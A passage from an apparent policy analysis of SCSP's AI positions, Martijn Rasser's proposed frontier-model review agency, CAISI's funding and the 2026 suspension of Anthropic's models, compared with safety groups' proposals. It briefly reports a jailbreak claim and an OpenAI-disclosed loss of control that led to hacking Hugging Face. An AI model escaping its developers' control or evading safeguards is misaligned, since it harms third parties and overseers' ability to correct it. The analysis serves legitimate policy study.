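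| SCSP's position in 2023 | In the July 2025 press release and newsletter |
|---|---|
| Focus on high-consequence uses | Restated as "targeted oversight" |
| Strengthen existing sector regulators | Absent, though the newsletter welcomes sending AI specialists to agencies |
| Consider a central AI authority | Absent |
| Require disclosure about models and training data | Absent |
| Require platforms to support a provenance standard | Absent |
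| Found a G20 forum on AI risk that includes China | Absent, and the newsletter treats the G20 as an arena of rivalry |

The specialists in the second row would mostly help agencies use AI. SCSP's 2022 proposal was to give regulators the expertise to oversee it.

The last row shows the clearest change. SCSP had earlier proposed the G20 as a place to cooperate on AI risk, but in 2025 Bajraktari listed it among the bodies that "increasingly serve as battlegrounds" over AI rules, and praised the plan for countering Chinese influence there. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a country can compete with a rival in a forum and still agree with it on some standards.

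It is harder to tell whether SCSP has given up on a central authority and mandatory disclosure. It doesn't withdraw either proposal in the two documents, and it had little reason to bring up a new regulator while welcoming a president's deregulatory plan.

The change of administration can't be the whole explanation either. In late 2023, when Biden was president and Washington was more open to new rules, Bajraktari's Senate statement already omitted the disclosure duty, and SCSP's framework omitted the central authority. SCSP may have cared less about these two proposals than about the investments it has asked every administration to make.

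SCSP has also run commissions on fusion energy, quantum computing and robotics. In December 2026 it published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the final report of a task force it ran with the chip maker Nvidia. The report proposes ways to help workers through disruption from AI and to make the country more competitive. Nvidia has a direct interest in the chip controls that SCSP supports, because it sells the chips.

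## What do SCSP's people propose for testing frontier models, and how does it compare with safety-focused groups?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that it would start restoring access the next day.

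According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the White House worried that China could get access. But Anthropic said the technique it had seen amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix any flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but a competent outside tester could have checked its claim.

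The government had such testers at CAISI. They seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but their results had little influence. Cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders fought over the decision instead.

### Rasser's proposal

The shutdown prompted the fullest proposal on frontier testing from anyone at SCSP. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser, SCSP's vice president for technology leadership, argued that Congress should create an independent agency to review frontier models for security risks. The article carries a note that the views are his own, so the proposal isn't SCSP policy.

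Rasser wants Congress to set up a body that can evaluate models and to give the government clear legal power to act on its findings. He thinks the June order rested on weak law. When a foreigner prompts a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unsettled whether export rules apply. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Congress must clearly authorise executive decisions of this importance. SCSP had warned about that doctrine in 2023, when it was planning to rely on agencies' existing powers.

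The new agency would use CAISI as its technical core. It would also accredit private evaluators, check developers' plans for fixing problems, and publish risk assessments alongside classified ones. It would carry out two kinds of review:

- **Before release**, the agency would have 30 days to examine a frontier model, with validation by a third party and written findings.
- **In an emergency**, when someone reports a credible and acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to assess it. It could then issue a temporary order, which would need independent validation and a written determination within 30 days.

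Rasser proposes four levels of remedy, so that the government has choices between doing nothing and a shutdown:

1. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer patches the model and monitors it.
2. If the model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer may release it on conditions, with narrower access and more logging.
3. If the model has a high-risk capability and users can bypass its safeguards, the agency imposes temporary restrictions and requires a fix.
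4. An acute threat to national security leads to an emergency order, a classified review and the involvement of other agencies.

The government would carry the burden of proof throughout. Developers could challenge an order in court, and the order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

In the article, Rasser doesn't define which models count as frontier models, or say whether a developer may go ahead if the agency hasn't finished its pre-release review by day 30. The emergency timetable also protects developers less than it appears to, because a false alarm could leave one under a temporary order for up to 30 days. That is longer than the June shutdown, although the restrictions should be milder.

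The levels also don't settle disputes about how serious a flaw is. Anthropic would have put the June jailbreak at the first level, but the government acted as if it belonged at the fourth. How well the levels work therefore depends heavily on whether CAISI has the technical skill to judge a flaw's severity.

### Can CAISI do the job?

Rasser admits that CAISI can't do it today. He puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He wants much more funding and cites proposals for $84 million and $100 million a year.

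Other sources broadly support his figures, though the comparison with Britain may be slightly exaggerated. In July 2026 Transformer reported that CAISI had about $15 million for the year, including half of a two-year loan, and that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends $80–90 million, so the $84 million proposal would bring CAISI's funding roughly level with Britain's.

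Rasser also points to the more than 40 evaluations CAISI has completed and to its testing agreements with five leading developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirms the agreements. The number of evaluations doesn't show how useful they were. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

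CAISI has become less stable since the spring. The White House removed one director in April after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). By November CAISI still had no permanent head, and the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

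It is less clear how much of its work CAISI has stopped publishing. In June Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop releasing its findings on frontier models, and the November report says CAISI has stopped publishing research. But NIST lists June and August 2026 releases of assessments of Chinese models, so the restriction can't cover everything.

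In June a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would raise CAISI's funding only to $20 million, the most that House spending rules allowed. Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop.

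### Do Rasser's answers to his critics hold up?

Critics worry that companies would capture the agency. Rasser answers that capture has already happened, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the June shutdown with no independent check or public record. He would protect the agency with fixed and staggered terms, public findings, conflict-of-interest rules, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. The last safeguard addresses a problem SCSP raised in its 2023 options memo.

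Rasser goes too far when he says the risk of capture would be "strictly less" than it is now. Private lobbying can distort a few decisions, but a captured agency could distort the review of every frontier model and give weak safety work official approval. Competition between evaluators could make this worse if developers choose and pay them, because a lenient evaluator would attract more business. Rasser doesn't say who would choose. To avoid this problem, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. Fixed terms only protect directors if the president can't dismiss them at will.

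Capture can also work in reverse, with the government making companies do what it wants. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that without a shared standard each developer has to negotiate with Washington alone, and that a company in a dispute with the government has little power to refuse. This is a good argument for something like Rasser's statute.

On delay, Rasser says the 30-day review would mostly run alongside tests that developers already do. This seems realistic for large companies. Anthropic says it, the US government, the British institute and others spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But the order came three days after that launch, so testing before release doesn't always prevent emergencies. Rasser's stronger point is that companies can plan for a scheduled review, while a sudden shutdown cuts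 off customers who already depend on the model. Whether the review is worth the delay depends on how often such shutdowns would happen without it, which Rasser doesn't estimate.

He also expects certification to help sales, as the FedRAMP programme did by giving US federal agencies a reusable security approval for cloud services. The comparison is weaker for foreign sales, because FedRAMP served agencies of the government that ran it. Foreign buyers would have to decide for themselves whether to trust an American certificate.

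The 72-hour limit is easier to defend. Rasser says the agency would check one specific claim against results it already had from the pre-release review, rather than evaluate a model from scratch. The June case fits this well, since the main question was whether Fable 5 had done anything that other public models couldn't. The limit would work less well for a model the agency had never reviewed, or for a danger that appears only over weeks of use. Speed also wasn't the main problem in June, when CAISI had apparently already tested the model and officials paid little attention.

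The last objection is that allies would rather build their own systems than join an American one. Rasser concedes that they have reason to, because US export decisions have become unpredictable. He proposes that allies first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and much later align their export controls. They could start from an existing network of ten governments and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Allies would gain some insight into American models they already use, and their companies would avoid repeating tests in each country.

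A public, court-reviewed process would address part of RUSI's criticism, which contrasts the classified threshold in the June 2026 executive order with the published powers of the EU's AI Office. But Washington could still cut allies off, so their underlying fear would remain. RUSI says the shutdown strengthened the case for home-grown models, and British defence companies are already planning one. Rasser claims that most allied bodies lack the access and staff for frontier reviews, but Britain is a large exception and would probably expect an equal say in the tests.

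### What SCSP and Schmidt have said

SCSP addressed very advanced AI as an organisation in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page memo to the president from January 2025 on how to beat China to AGI. The memo recommended a national infrastructure bank, a computing cluster on a military base, and several parallel government programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. It also asked the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals turn against the United States.

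The memo does include binding rules. SCSP wanted the government to mandate cybersecurity standards for developing and deploying AGI, regulate the protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and place strict export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data. These rules address theft, sabotage and misuse by adversaries. SCSP didn't propose testing models for dangerous abilities before release or discuss AI that escapes its developers' control. It noted that a Chinese institute was working on "safe and controllable AGI systems" but set no such goal for the United States. Bajraktari may have meant protection from adversaries when he later called for "secure" AGI.

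Schmidt took a different position in his own name two months later, in March 2025, when he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. The three argue that a race for dominance endangers every country because a state might lose control of its AI or use it to threaten everyone else. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage any project that looked likely to lead to either outcome, and the threat of sabotage could deter reckless projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The paper also recommends keeping AI chips away from rogue actors and strengthening the American economy and military.

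The paper and the SCSP memo both support export controls and sabotage. But the memo promises American "dominance for the next century", while the paper warns that pursuing dominance could provoke an attack or lead to a loss of control. The paper therefore shouldn't be treated as SCSP's view, even though Schmidt chairs SCSP. Some safety writers think the paper is too optimistic. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi objected that current methods for making AI follow instructions won't work on superintelligence.

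### How safety-focused groups differ

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a research and advocacy nonprofit whose Action Fund lobbies for its ideas. The fund built its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan around *Superintelligence Strategy*. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* called for stricter chip controls, technology to verify where chips are, and stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers. It also suggested that the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, might focus on enforcing export controls, which could have left it less time to test models.

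The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research nonprofit, put more emphasis on testing. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a government centre to evaluate models under voluntary agreements. The tests would cover deception, scheming and the ability to automate AI research, as well as cyberattacks and weapons. In May 2026, *After Mythos*, by IAPS researchers Rosen and Covino, called for CAISI to have a legal basis and at least $84 million a year. It also proposed that CAISI test the models companies use internally, because these are often more capable than the released ones.

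The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, goes furthest. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. FLI also funds more moderate work by others, such as the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing that recommends stricter oversight of the most capable systems, much of it led by CAISI. The wider report from that project, *Converging Risks* (2026), says its views aren't necessarily those of its funders, so it isn't evidence of FLI's position.

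| | Rasser | SCSP's AGI memo | CAIS and its Action Fund | IAPS | FLI's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk feared | Misuse of powerful models, and erratic government action | China reaching AGI first | Dangerous AI spreading, and an unmanaged race | Theft, misuse and loss of control | Superintelligence that nobody can control |
| Review of models | Binding | None proposed | Stronger reporting requirements | Voluntary | Not covered |
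| Who reviews | New agency and accredited evaluators | – | – | CAISI and accredited evaluators | – |
| Remedies | Four levels, from a patch to an emergency order | Security rules, export controls and sabotage | Chip controls and deterrence | Security standards and crisis response | A ban |
| Slowing or halting development | Can hold back single models | Wants to speed up | Would deter dangerous projects abroad | No general halt | Halt work on superintelligence |
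| China | Competitor for world markets | Rival to beat | Rival to deter, in a race to manage | Adversary to keep from advanced chips | Not mentioned |

SCSP, Rasser and the safety groups agree on a lot. Rasser and IAPS both want CAISI to have a legal basis and several times its present budget. SCSP and IAPS want strong protection for model weights, and SCSP, IAPS and the CAIS Action Fund all support chip controls. These measures appeal equally to people who worry about China and people who worry about AI itself, because both see a stolen model as a problem.

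More surprisingly, Rasser's review is stricter than anything in the submissions from the CAIS Action Fund and IAPS. This is probably partly because both groups were writing in early 2025 to an administration that had asked how to avoid burdening companies, and they may have asked for less than they wanted. But IAPS still relied on voluntary agreements in May 2026, two months before Rasser's article.

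They differ more on loss of control. Rasser writes about jailbreaks, misuse and national security, but never mentions a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The agency he proposes would also inherit CAISI's current focus on "demonstrable risks". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as examples of these risks, and Rosen and Covino want to add loss of control to that list. According to FedScoop, OpenAI disclosed in the same month as Rasser's article a loss of control that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

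They also disagree about the race with China. Rasser fears that unpredictable shutdowns will push customers towards cheaper Chinese models, and he defends his agency partly as a way to keep those customers. In *AI Safety Newsletter #60*, the Center for AI Safety welcomed the Action Plan's research and testing measures but criticised its "zero-sum race narrative" and said the United States should manage the race instead of only speeding it up. By September 2026, some company leaders were also talking about restraint. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

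The agency Rasser proposes could perhaps keep a dangerous model off the market for a long time, since restrictions could continue if independent validators confirmed the danger. But it would normally see a model only about 30 days before release, after the developer had trained it and possibly used it internally for months. FLI, by contrast, wants to stop developers from building superintelligence at all.
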